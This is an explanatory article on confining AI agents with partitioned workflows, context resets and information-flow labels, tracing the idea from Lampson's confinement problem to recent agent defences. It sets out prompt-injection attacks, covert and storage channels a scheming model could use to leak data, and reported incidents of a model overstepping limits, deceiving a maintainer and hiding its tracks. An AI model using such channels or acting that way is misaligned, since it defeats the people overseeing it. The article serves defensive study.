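# Can partitioned AI agent workflows stop a model from leaking information?

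## The confinement problem and how agent workflows are partitioned

In computer security, confinement means ensuring that a program given confidential data cannot pass it to anyone but its caller. Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, posed the problem in 1973, when many users commonly shared one large computer. The problem has returned with AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. An agent that can open a company's files and browse the web has both access to confidential data and a way to send it out.

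One response is to partition the workflow so that a separate model call runs each step, with its own working material and permissions. The step that reads the secret files has no network connection, and a different step, which never sees those files, handles the network. This has obvious appeal as a defense against accidents and clumsy attacks. It is much less clear how well it holds against a model that is itself trying to pass information out, because the steps have to hand something to each other to finish the work. Operating-system researchers spent decades on a very similar problem, starting from Lampson's three-page paper.

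### Lampson's problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a program, the customer, that calls another program, the service, to process its data. The service was supplied by a third party, the owner, who may want that data. Ordinary access control lets the customer decide which files the service can open, but it doesn't protect the data the customer has to hand over for the job.

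Lampson saw two ways the service could harm the customer, by doing the work badly or by leaking the input to the service's owner. Bad work leaves evidence, since the customer can show the owner the wrong outputs and ask for a refund, but a leak generally leaves no sign that it happened.

Butler Lampson wanted to be able to confine an arbitrary program, meaning that no program could leak information once confined. A program that works when free might stop working under confinement, and one that tried to escape might get stuck.

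Lampson then listed the leaks he could think of and sorted the channels behind them into three kinds. One kind, storage, is anything the supervisor (the core of the operating system) maintains that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. Files are the obvious example. Some supervisor state doesn't look like storage, and Lampson thought the main difficulty with this kind of channel was identifying every form of storage.

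Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce. His example is the bill. The service's owner must get a copy, so the bill can reveal something about the customer's data. If the customer restricts the bill's form, the leak shrinks to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures.

Lampson described covert channels as those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the service's effect on the machine's load. The definition has since changed, and a covert channel is now any path that carries information although nobody intended it for communication. Storage channels carry information through stored state, and timing channels carry it through the timing of events.

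Under Lampson's rules, a confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. A procedure is memoryless if it has no variables that outlive the call and uses no variables shared with other code. Lampson thought most systems at the time made this easy to enforce. A memoryless program is confined if it is also totally isolated, meaning that it makes no calls on any other program. Total isolation is unworkable in practice, because input, output and the sharing of processor time all involve the supervisor, whether or not the program asks for it.

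So Lampson replaced isolation with a weaker rule, transitivity, under which a confined program may call another if the customer trusts the second program or confines it too. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it, which is justified only if its designers have found and blocked every channel it offers. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity, but for the sake of argument he treated his own list as complete.

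Lampson thought that fairly straightforward techniques could stop leaks through storage. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, under which the caller determines everything that the confined program puts into them. The customer would therefore write his own bill, as already happens with purchase orders, though Lampson admitted that the idea sounds absurd. The vendor publishes its terms, the customer computes the sum, and the vendor can refuse the job. The last rule, enforcement, requires the supervisor to make the program's behaviour in the covert channels match the caller's specification, which may mean slowing the program down or generating disk traffic that serves no other purpose.

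Enforcement is simple in concept but may take a lot of computing resources, since hiding the difference between a light job and a heavy one means making the light one look heavy. Lampson therefore ended his rules with a less demanding option for a customer who will accept some leakage, which is to bound the capacity of the covert channels. The channels stay open, but the customer knows how much can leak through them. Lampson gave this idea only one sentence, but operating-system engineers later developed it and measured real channels in bits per second.

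### Calls, contexts and permissions

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, and each such exchange is a model call. The context is all the text available to the model during the call, including its instructions, any documents, and the results of earlier work. In an ordinary deployment, the model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change between calls. One call can therefore pass information to the next only through the context or through something outside the model, such as a file.

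Tools are the functions that let a model affect anything beyond its own text. They read files, query databases, fetch web pages or run code. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format. An orchestrating program, which is ordinary software, reads the request, carries it out or refuses it, and puts the result into the context. The same program decides which call comes next and what goes into it.

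This division of labour makes it possible to set permissions for each step. A step's permissions are the data, tools and network access it may use, and the orchestrating program and the underlying machine can enforce them without the model's cooperation. A model can ignore an instruction not to use the network, so enforcing that rule means removing the connection. It has to be removed from the machine itself, not just from the list of permitted tools, because a tool that runs arbitrary code can do whatever its machine can do. Some systems also attach information labels to the data, which state who may receive it or how far its source can be trusted.

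A context reset starts a step with an empty context, so the model receives only what the orchestrating program gives it. The handoff message is whatever one step is allowed to pass to the next.

For example, a company might want to publish a yearly report on complaints about its service. Step A can access only the confidential customer records, and it extracts the relevant facts from them. Step B analyses the extract without access to the records or the network. Step C, the only step with network access, writes up the analysis and publishes the report. The orchestrating program resets the context before every step and passes A's handoff message to B and B's to C.

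Most of Lampson's roles map easily onto this workflow. The company is the customer, and it acts through the orchestrating program. The people in its records may also be called customers, but not in Lampson's sense. The model is the service in all three steps. The owner is harder to match. In Lampson's 1973 account, the owner supplied the program and waited for the data to arrive. The literal counterpart is the model's developer, but the recipient who matters is whoever can read what step C sends out, and that person may have no connection to the developer. Within the workflow, step C is in the position of the owner's unconfined program, because it can already send information out and lacks only the secret.

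With a context reset, a model call meets the memorylessness rule about as well as Lampson's procedure did, provided that files, caches and anything else the steps share also count as memory. Removing tools and network access from steps A and B brings them close to total isolation, but they can't reach it because each has to pass something on.

The workflow has trouble satisfying Lampson's transitivity rule. Lampson defined a call as any transfer of control that the confined program causes. The orchestrating program starts step B, so step A calls nobody under this definition. But step B still receives step A's text, and the rule is of little use unless it covers handoffs as well as calls. Read that way, it requires the company to trust or confine every step that receives material derived from the records. Step B complies because it runs under confinement. Step C does not, because it has network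 access and runs on the same model that the company is unwilling to trust. The message from B to C therefore breaks the rule, and the design has to rely on masking to prevent a leak there.

Masking works better for a bill, which a customer can compute from a price list, than for an analysis. The company runs step B because it cannot compute the findings in advance. It can still fix the message's length, the answers it may contain and when it is sent, but the model determines the rest. The amount of information the model can still convey after all such defences is called the residual capacity.

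The orchestrating program enforces the partition, along with the operating system and hardware it runs on. These belong to the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. The model is outside that base, which is much of the approach's appeal, because the company can inspect a few thousand lines of orchestrating code in a way that nobody can yet inspect a model's weights.

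### Bits, entropy and capacity

The size of a leak can be measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. A choice among four equally likely options carries two bits, because identifying it takes two such questions, one to pick a pair and one to pick within it. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits.

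Options are seldom equally likely. Entropy is the average information per choice when their probabilities differ:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i. For the fair coin, both probabilities are ½ and H is 1 bit. Suppose step B may send step C only one of four words about this year's complaints: falling, steady, rising or alarming. If all four are equally likely, H is 2 bits. If the answer is "steady" in 97% of runs and each of the others in 1%, H drops to about 0.24 bits, because a reader could nearly always guess the answer.

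Capacity is the most information that a channel can reliably carry, whatever use the sender makes of it. Formally it is the maximum, over every way of choosing the inputs X, of the mutual information

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

which is the receiver's uncertainty about X before seeing the output Y, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The four-way message has a capacity of 2 bits. It keeps that capacity even at the company where complaints hardly ever change and honest messages average 0.24 bits. An honest step B says "steady" nearly every time because complaints are steady. A step B that is trying to leak has no reason to respect the facts about complaints and can use all four answers equally often. Past traffic therefore gives no assurance about the worst case, and a security bound has to rest on capacity.

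Noise reduces a channel's capacity, but only a great deal of noise eliminates it. If a one-bit message is flipped 11% of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit to about half a bit. It reaches zero only at 50%, where the output has nothing to do with the input. Lampson made the same point about machine load, noting that if a program has any effect on the system, however small, suitable coding can get information through reliably, though perhaps at a very low rate.

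The capacity of each message, multiplied by how often messages are sent, gives the capacity over time. A workflow that sends one message an hour, chosen from four options, can pass at most 48 bits a day by that route. A page of 3,000 characters, stored at eight bits each, cannot contain more than 24,000 bits. Readable prose carries only a small part of that maximum, but the comparison shows how much more could leak when the company lets step B write freely. Even a leak of a few bits can do serious harm, since one yes-or-no answer can matter a great deal to somebody who has planned how to use it.

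### A misled model and a scheming model

Two different things could make step A act against the company. One is prompt injection, in which the model receives hostile text as data and obeys it as an instruction. Suppose an outsider fills in the company's complaint form with an instruction addressed to whatever AI system processes the form. Step A reads it along with the rest of the records. If the model obeys, it does so because it has failed to distinguish the company's instructions from an outsider's, not because it has an aim of its own.

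Partitioning is well suited to blocking hostile instructions in the complaint form. Step A reads the form but has no network access, and step C has network access but never sees the form, so an instruction would have to pass through two handoffs intact to reach step C. Models are also getting better at resisting such text. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 model had achieved the best result to date on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan.

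That result has little bearing on the other danger, a scheming model, which covertly pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, adds in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) that such a model might hide its true capabilities and objectives from the people and processes meant to control it.

A scheming model can leak information without any hostile text entering the workflow. Steps A, B and C all run on the same weights, and a context reset doesn't change them, so an aim learned in training is present in every step. Filtering the complaint forms would not help. The model might also behave well throughout testing and leak only later. A defence against prompt injection can target the outputs that a misled model is likely to produce, but a defence against a scheming model has to hold for every output that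 step A can produce, which is the worst case that capacity measures.

Evidence from 2026 on whether present models scheme points more towards recklessness than towards hidden aims, though some of it is worrying. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a running list of its findings, includes a July assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. Anthropic studied four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. It found biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of the task, but no goals beyond the task and no attempts to evade oversight. A test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July fits this pattern less well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that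 Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, describes one sequence in which the agent used fake identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code, then edited its earlier activity to look harmless when challenged. This conduct was covert, even if it served the assigned task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the scenario in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models. By September Anthropic had raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty that such incidents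 had created. Reassuring test results are also weaker evidence than they appear, because models often detect that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's own finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for the newer Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice.

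Specialists disagree about what the July incident means. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and said the danger comes from the people who equip agents to do damage. AISI had, after all, switched on internet access deliberately and disabled the developers' safety filters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, was more struck that agents from several developers kept taking unauthorised routes whenever they looked useful.

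For the company with the complaint records, the disagreement matters less than it might seem. A model that treats a boundary as an obstacle to its task will try to get past it with or without a hidden aim, and step A's permissions have to hold in both cases. AISI (2026) takes a similar position on its own test environments, which it now says must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

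## Permissions and information labels at each step

If step A's permissions have to hold however the model behaves, somebody must decide what the step may read and where it may write. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), written at MITRE, a US government research contractor, supplied the best-known rule for this, which military computing needed. In its scheme, every file has a classification and every running program has a clearance. A program may read only files at or below its clearance and write only to files at or above it.

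Most people expect access control to include the restriction on reading. The restriction on writing confines information by stopping a program that has read a top-secret file from copying it into an unclassified one. In the complaints workflow, step A would have a confidential clearance, so it could read the customer records but not write to anything public. Step C would have a public clearance, so it could publish but not open the records.

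### The disk quota

In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a meeting at MITRE about an experimental security kernel, the small core of an operating system that enforces the access rules. Millen had just proved mathematically that the kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model. Lee Schiller, the kernel's designer, then explained how a highly cleared program could signal to a less cleared one by using up the disk quota, which Millen found "profoundly disturbing".

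The proof was correct, but the model covers only reads and writes of the objects that its user has listed, and the remaining disk space was not listed. Per-step permissions for an agent have the same gap, since a step may affect things that nobody thought to list. Operating-system researchers later developed methods for finding such unlisted resources, including the shared resource matrix.

### Denning's lattice

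A single scale from public to top secret is too coarse for most data. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, generalised it to any set of labels with a flow relation and a join. The relation A → B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. The join A ⊕ B is the label of anything computed from information labelled A and information labelled B. If a program combines a medical record with a financial one, the result may go only to places cleared for both.

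A lattice is a finite, partially ordered set in which any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Denning argued that consistent flow rules require this structure. If information may flow from A to B and from B to C, the rules must also allow it to flow from A to C. Otherwise, a program could get around the ban on direct flow by going through B. With this structure, a system can check each operation separately, because a sequence of secure operations is also secure.

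Denning also distinguished explicit flows from implicit ones. Copying a record into a message is an explicit flow. An implicit flow passes through a decision. Suppose an assistant creates a calendar event only when an email asks for a meeting. Anyone who can see the calendar learns something about the email from whether an event appears, even if none of the email's text does. To catch this, a system has to label the decision and pass that label to everything that depends on the decision.

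When labels change while a program runs, a change of label or a refused operation can itself reveal information. Denning therefore saw an advantage in checking the whole program before it starts, so that it can't leak information by provoking refusals. Denning's model covers Lampson's storage and legitimate channels but explicitly leaves out effects on the system's load. According to Millen, tools that later applied the model to real systems also reported channels that weren't there.

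### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined security by what an observer can see, without reference to any particular access rule. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) gives their definition compactly. A machine has states, and each action changes the state and returns an output. Every action a belongs to a domain, dom(a), which could be a user or a step in a workflow. A policy lists which domains may influence which others.

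Take any sequence of actions α. Write test(α, a) for the output of action a after the machine has run α from its initial state. Write purge(α, v) for what is left of α after deleting every action by a domain that may not influence v. The machine is secure if, for every α and every a,

test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a)

A system passes this test if an observer gets the same answer whether or not the forbidden domains did anything. Millen's kernel fails because its answer to the less cleared program's request for disk space depends on what the highly cleared program did earlier. Deleting those earlier actions changes the output, even though nobody classed the quota as an object.

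Nobody can check every possible sequence one by one. Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding theorem replaces that task with three conditions on single actions. First, an action must return the same output in any two states that look alike to the domain performing it. Second, if two states look alike to a domain, they must still look alike to it after the same action is performed in both. Third, if a domain is not allowed to influence an observer, its actions must leave the observer's view unchanged.

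Noninterference is a good standard for a scheming model because it must hold for every sequence of actions, including any the model would choose. The proof is about the machine around the model, so it requires no assumption about the model's aims. But it depends on how the machine is described. Millen points out that the definition applies to abstract automata, and a description without a clock cannot support any conclusion about timing.

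The test's other problem is that useful systems often fail it by design. The company's report is supposed to depend on the complaint records, so the records affect what its readers see, which is interference.

### How FIDES labels an agent's data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system for language-model agents. A planning model chooses the agent's tool calls one at a time, and FIDES labels every message, call and result.

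Each label has a confidentiality part, which lists the people who may read the data, and an integrity part, which marks the data as trusted or untrusted. Software around each tool attaches the labels when the tool reads data. It can label a whole result or single fields, so an email's date can be labeled trusted and its body untrusted. When FIDES combines data, it keeps only the readers that all the sources have in common, and it marks the result as untrusted if any source is untrusted. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both.

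FIDES labels the planning model's context with the join of the labels on everything in it. The model's reply gets the same label, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced it. After the model has read one untrusted email, for example, everything it writes counts as untrusted.

Before FIDES carries out a tool call, ordinary code checks the call against a policy. For consequential actions, such as a bank transfer, the choice of tool and its arguments must come from a trusted context. For actions that send data out, everyone who can read the destination must be allowed to read the data. A deployment can require either condition or both.

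A simple version of this soon gets stuck, because one incoming email can bar the agent from most of its tools. FIDES therefore hides data that would make the context's label more restrictive. It stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to another tool without seeing the contents. If the task requires reading the contents, the planning model can send a question to a quarantined model, a separate call with no tools. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this split between planning and quarantined models in 2023.

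Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planning model fetches the emails, and FIDES hides their text from it. The planning model uses the quarantined model to check whether the emails contain a request, and restricts the reply to yes or no. Reading the reply exposes the planning model to one bit of untrusted data. If the reply is yes, a second quarantined call extracts the date, time and participants into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading it. FIDES records the type of each answer in its label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no but block untrusted free text.

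Costa and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated environments. The benchmark also has 36 injection tasks, each a goal that an attacker pursues by planting instructions in data the agent reads. They paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment and used an attack that assumes knowledge of the agent's tools. They treated a field as untrusted if any injection in the benchmark targeted it. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, served as both the planning model and the quarantined model. The attack counts below exclude cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored, and the completion rates come from runs without attacks.

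| Planner | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels or checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and checks only | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks alone stopped every attack, but they also cut average task completion across the four environments from 84% to 42%. Hiding data in variables raised it only to 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the checks-only planner doubled from 8 percentage points to 16. Many of the remaining failures were correct refusals. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which an integrity rule is meant to prevent.

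The experiment provides less evidence about confidentiality, because the tested version of FIDES hid data only if it was untrusted, whether or not it was secret, and left out the restricted answer types.

The formal guarantee is also weaker than noninterference. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of tool calls, changing the secret data cannot change what those calls write to public places. The property does not cover the agent's choice of sequence, so someone who can watch the calls may still learn something from that choice. It also does not cover timing or the length of network packets. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because, they argue, full noninterference would essentially forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent has accessed a secret.

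### Labels on steps A, B and C

In the complaints workflow, each form might start out readable only by the customer who wrote it and the company's complaints staff. It is also untrusted, because an outsider wrote it. Step A reads a thousand forms. Only the staff may read all of them, so only the staff may read A's extract. The extract is also untrusted, because the forms are.

Step B starts with a clean context after the reset, but its context takes on the extract's label as soon as the extract arrives. The same happens at step C. When C tries to publish, the check blocks it because only the complaints staff are permitted to read the information, and anyone can read what is published at the destination. A rule that allows consequential actions only from a trusted context would also block it.

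The label has to persist when the context is reset. Denning found that two early systems could lose track of a flow when one program finished and another took over, because neither system kept the first program's label after it ended. In the company's workflow, the orchestrating program itself has to attach the label to the handoff message. The check is worth very little if the program relies on step B to report how sensitive step B's own analysis is.

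With the labels in place, the workflow can read, extract and analyse, but it can never publish. Under the rules, blocking publication is correct because the report derives from confidential records written by strangers. These rules only let labels become more restrictive, so a long enough workflow tends to produce data that nobody outside the company may read and no important action may use. The company needs declassification, an authorised release of information that its label would otherwise block.

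### Who may lower a label

Rushby describes the classic arrangement, in which information may pass from Top Secret to Confidential only through a trusted component called a downgrader. Ordinary noninterference cannot express this rule, because if Top Secret may influence the downgrader and the downgrader may influence Confidential, then Top Secret may also influence Confidential directly. Rushby uses a modified definition, under which an action at Top Secret may affect what is visible at Confidential only if the downgrader acts in between. Proving that a system meets this definition shows that information cannot bypass the downgrader. The proof doesn't cover what the downgrader should let through, which Rushby, discussing a similar design for encryption, calls "a separate problem".

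*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES to make better use of human approval. Prudentia can ask its user to endorse untrusted data, which raises the data's trust label. If a harmless email contains ten chores, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. On AgentDojo, this design reduced human interventions by up to a factor of 1.9. Kolluri and colleagues considered a matching option for confidentiality but left it out. They argue that whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation, so the user should approve each outgoing call separately.

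*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that puts release decisions in registered components outside the model. When APPA refuses a call, it reports which approved routes could make the call acceptable. An authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, can issue a ruling that lets one exact call through. The ruling changes no labels, so the approval doesn't carry over to later calls. A sanitizer produces a cleaned copy of the data, for example without personal details, and gives the copy a less restrictive label within limits the operator has set. APPA also lets an agent do risky reading in a temporary branch of its context, which can return values such as numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list, but no free text. Fitting the required format doesn't lower a value's label, because even a short answer carries information.

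In tests with three 2026 models on two benchmarks, no attack succeeded in 1,320 episodes under APPA, and the models completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks. On the benchmark of office workflows, attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of episodes with the protections open. When Kravchenko and colleagues removed APPA's suggested routes for one of the models, completion on that benchmark fell to 35%, still with no successful attacks, so most of the system's usefulness comes from suggesting other routes after a refusal. If the episodes were independent, the absence of successful attacks would put the true success rate below about 0.23% with 95% confidence, but they repeat just 44 task designs, so the result needs some caution. Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because current frontier models resist its planted instructions unaided, so a low attack rate on that benchmark is less impressive than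 it was in 2025.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system designed to stop outsiders from talking a personal assistant into revealing the private records it holds. FlowSeal labels records by ownership, using information such as email senders and document permissions. Code outside the assistant intercepts every outgoing message. If the recipient has no prior approval or ban, the code sends the relevant records and the proposed message to a second, isolated language model, which answers SAFE or BLOCKED. This second model never sees the conversation, so outsiders can't argue with it directly.

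Shim and colleagues found that outsiders who presented disclosure as ordinary work could extract 44% to 76% of the sensitive items from an assistant with an elaborate privacy prompt. FlowSeal kept leakage between 0% and 3.3% across eight attacks. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence.

A test with the checker disabled shows how much FlowSeal relies on it. When FlowSeal blocked every message to an unknown recipient, leakage in one of the attacks was 1.3%, but no tasks were completed. The record owners ignored all requests for consent in this setup, so there was no other way to get these messages through. When FlowSeal allowed every such message, completion rose to 79.4% and leakage to 24.9%. Shim and colleagues prove that protected information cannot reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly returns SAFE, so this guarantee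 depends on a language model's judgement.

The checker wouldn't solve the company's problem anyway, because it is instructed to block anything derivable from a protected record, and the complaints report is derivable from thousands of them. It is good at clearing messages that picked up a restrictive label but contain nothing secret. Releasing part of a real secret requires the owner's consent. When owners were ready to consent, FlowSeal disclosed the requested items in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% for the prompt-based defences.

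### When the model is the adversary

Nearly all of this work defends a well-meaning model against hostile data. Kolluri and colleagues state that their agent, like earlier agents of this type, trusts the user, the planning model and the tools, and that only the data sources may be hostile. Shim and colleagues also assume that the assistant would not leak information on purpose.

Much of the protection remains when that assumption fails. Labels depend on where the data came from, so step A's extract stays restricted to staff, however it is worded, until somebody declassifies it. The checks also run in code that the model cannot alter. Kravchenko and colleagues make this explicit by leaving the model out of the trusted computing base. They prove that even an adversarial model that controls every prompt cannot get a call past an unmet release requirement, unless a registered authority has the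 power to approve the exception. The proof assumes that the tool descriptions, sanitizers and checking code are correct.

One common policy does not stop a scheming model from leaking data. Prudentia lets a tool send data out if the recipients may read it, or if the model chose the call in a trusted context. Costa and colleagues defend this kind of exception for trusted contexts by arguing that a disclosure made with no untrusted data in view can be assumed to be intentional. But a scheming model may leak data intentionally, and a trusted context shows only that no outsider misled it. A company worried about scheming should always require that the recipients be permitted to read the data, and accept that more calls will need approval.

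The agent's choice of actions is harder to deal with. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an observer can learn from which calls the agent makes, even though the model choosing those calls has read a secret. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) removes most of that choice. Its planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs and never sees a tool's output. A checker then goes through the plan once, applies each condition's label to every step that depends on it, and rejects an unsafe plan before any step runs. This is close to what Denning recommended for ordinary programs.

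SPA also keeps labels on results that it stores for later requests. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent saves a fraudulent invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. Tuesday's planning model receives a description that Monday's planning model wrote before the invoice arrived. The account number stays hidden and is still labeled untrusted when the payment step tries to use it.

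Girrens and Wang exclude alignment failures from their threat model and did not test a scheming model. Their design should still constrain one better than FIDES does. The planning model finishes its plan before it sees the current request's secrets, so the plan can depend on them only at branches that the checker has already labelled. The quarantined model reads the secrets, but it has no tools, and its output keeps the label of what it read.

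Label checks greatly reduced task completion in Girrens and Wang's AgentDojo tests with GPT-5.4 nano. Writing the plan first held attack success to 0.4% even with the checks off. Turning them on lowered it to 0.0% over 949 attack runs but cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. In a version that spreads each task over several requests, attack success fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Two of the remaining "successes" were runs in which SPA had rejected the plan. These results may understate the value of the checks, because the benchmark contains no model that is trying to leak, which is the case where tracking implicit flows would matter most. Most rejections came from integrity rules, because plans used untrusted results in actions that require trusted ones. A company that cared only about leaks could relax those rules and might lose fewer tasks, though Girrens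 and Wang did not measure this.

The benchmarks and attacks differ too much to conclude that FlowSeal, at 72.4%, is better than SPA, at 29.0%. The designs also fail differently. SPA has no way to declassify, so it would reject the plan to publish the complaints report. FlowSeal can release text, but its leakage was measured with an assistant that outsiders had fooled. A scheming assistant could word its messages to get past the checker, and if the checker ran on the same weights, the company would be relying on the model it distrusts to approve its own output.

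None of the four systems covers resources that carry no label. Kravchenko and colleagues put covert channels from a malicious model out of scope, and the other three groups exclude various side channels. If two steps shared a disk quota, as the programs on Millen's kernel did, none of these systems would detect it unless someone had labeled the quota.

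## What a context reset erases and what the steps still share

A context reset limits what data a step has, while permissions and labels limit what the step may do with it. In the complaints workflow, the reset before step B removes the complaint forms, step A's instructions, the results of A's tool calls and any reasoning A wrote while deciding what to extract.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a reset works in code. In its main design, a model acting as orchestrator divides a task among specialist models. The software starts a new conversation for every call to a specialist, containing only the orchestrator's instruction. The specialist doesn't see the user's original request, the orchestrator's reasoning or the other specialists' results unless the orchestrator pastes them in. The software enforces this, so the reset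 doesn't depend on how the specialist behaves.

### Clearing memory for the next user

According to the US National Computer Security Center's 1992 *Object Reuse Guide*, security testers found between about 1969 and 1973 that shared computers typically did not clear a user's working memory at the end of a session. The next user to receive that memory also received its contents. This was often unintentional, but a curious user could keep requesting memory and search it for anything interesting.

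The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's standard for evaluating secure computers, addressed this with a requirement called object reuse. Before the system gives storage to a new user, nothing the previous user produced may remain available in it, even in encrypted form. A system may erase storage when one user gives it up or when the next user receives it, or it may stop users from reading anything they haven't written themselves. If it waits until the next user receives the storage, it must protect the old data until then.

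The critical step is finding all the storage. A file that looks like one object to its user consists of blocks on a disk, a record of where those blocks are, and sometimes copies in faster memory. The guide therefore advises designers to list every object that users can see, identify its parts, and check every operation that creates, releases, extends, shortens or moves it. Designers often forgot registers, the small stores inside a processor, that were new to the product or rarely used. A cache could also keep supplying parts of a file after its owner had deleted it.

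Copies of an agent's context can also remain after a reset. The orchestrating program may discard A's conversation while another copy stays in a log or in a cache at the company that hosts the model.

The older requirement also assumes that the first user doesn't intend to leak anything. The National Computer Security Center treats disclosure through uncleared memory as inadvertent, with the risk that a second user may search for the first user's data. That assumption doesn't hold if a scheming model runs both steps, because the first step may deliberately leave information for the second to find.

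CSF Tools' *SC-4* gives the current wording of the rule, from the US government's catalogue of security controls. The rule explicitly excludes covert channels and components with only a single user or role. A company that ran steps A, B and C under one account could therefore argue that it didn't have to clear anything between them. To benefit from the rule, the company has to treat the steps as different users.

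### Files, logs, summaries and memory

Many agents are designed to keep information from one session to the next. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant released in November 2025, runs on its user's computer and can work with files, email and calendars. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw and three similar agents as though each were an operating system. It compares the model to an untrusted user, the software around the model to the kernel, tools to system calls, the context to working memory, and files to disk storage.

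When a message arrives, these agents start a new list of messages for the model, but this doesn't fully reset the context. The software first retrieves the earlier session and any relevant memories and writes them into the model's opening instructions. If a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet, the model may know where the user lives because an earlier session saved it.

Several kinds of stored material can outlast a reset:

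| What remains | What it may contain | How a later step may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Working files | Documents, tool outputs, unfinished results | By opening the same folder |
| Repositories and libraries | Code, designs, installed extensions | By running them or building on them |
| Logs and session histories | Messages, tool calls and results | By reading them, or when the software reloads a session |
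| Summaries | A shortened version of an earlier context | In place of the original conversation |
| Long-term memory | User preferences and lessons from earlier work | In its opening instructions |
| Settings and queued tasks | The agent's identity, credentials and pending jobs | Through the software that starts and equips it |

Pirch and colleagues class the agent's identity, credentials and permissions as persistent state. They class session histories, tool outputs, logs and queued tasks as ephemeral state, because the agent can delete them after each job and still work. The distinction is not very secure, since a memory update can copy ephemeral material into a permanent file.

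Agents summarize their context when it grows too long or when the user asks, and an error or a planted instruction can survive in the summary and affect later work. If the model writes the summary, it also chooses what to keep, so the summary can carry information between steps just as a handoff message can. A company that restricts messages between steps but lets the model write its own memory file has left a second route for that information.

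In all four agents, successive tools share one context, so each tool's output can influence every later call. By contrast, ordinary programs chained in a script can't read each other's memory and exchange only what they explicitly pass on. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate policy in the agents for isolating one tool's results from the next tool, although a summary may happen to drop some of the material. They suggest giving each tool call its own context, with only the data it needs and explicit inputs and outputs. A partitioned workflow applies much the same idea to whole steps.

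They also ran 16 attack scenarios against each agent where applicable, restoring a virtual machine to the same clean state before each run. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Five scenarios tested the separation between users, sessions or skills, which are installable packages of instructions and sometimes programs. OpenClaw failed all five, as did NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. Nanobot, a minimal agent, failed three, and IronClaw, a security-focused one, failed all three that applied to it.

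All four agents let one user obtain another user's data. In the three agents where the tests applied, a skill could also read another skill's intermediate file and overwrite the agent's memory.

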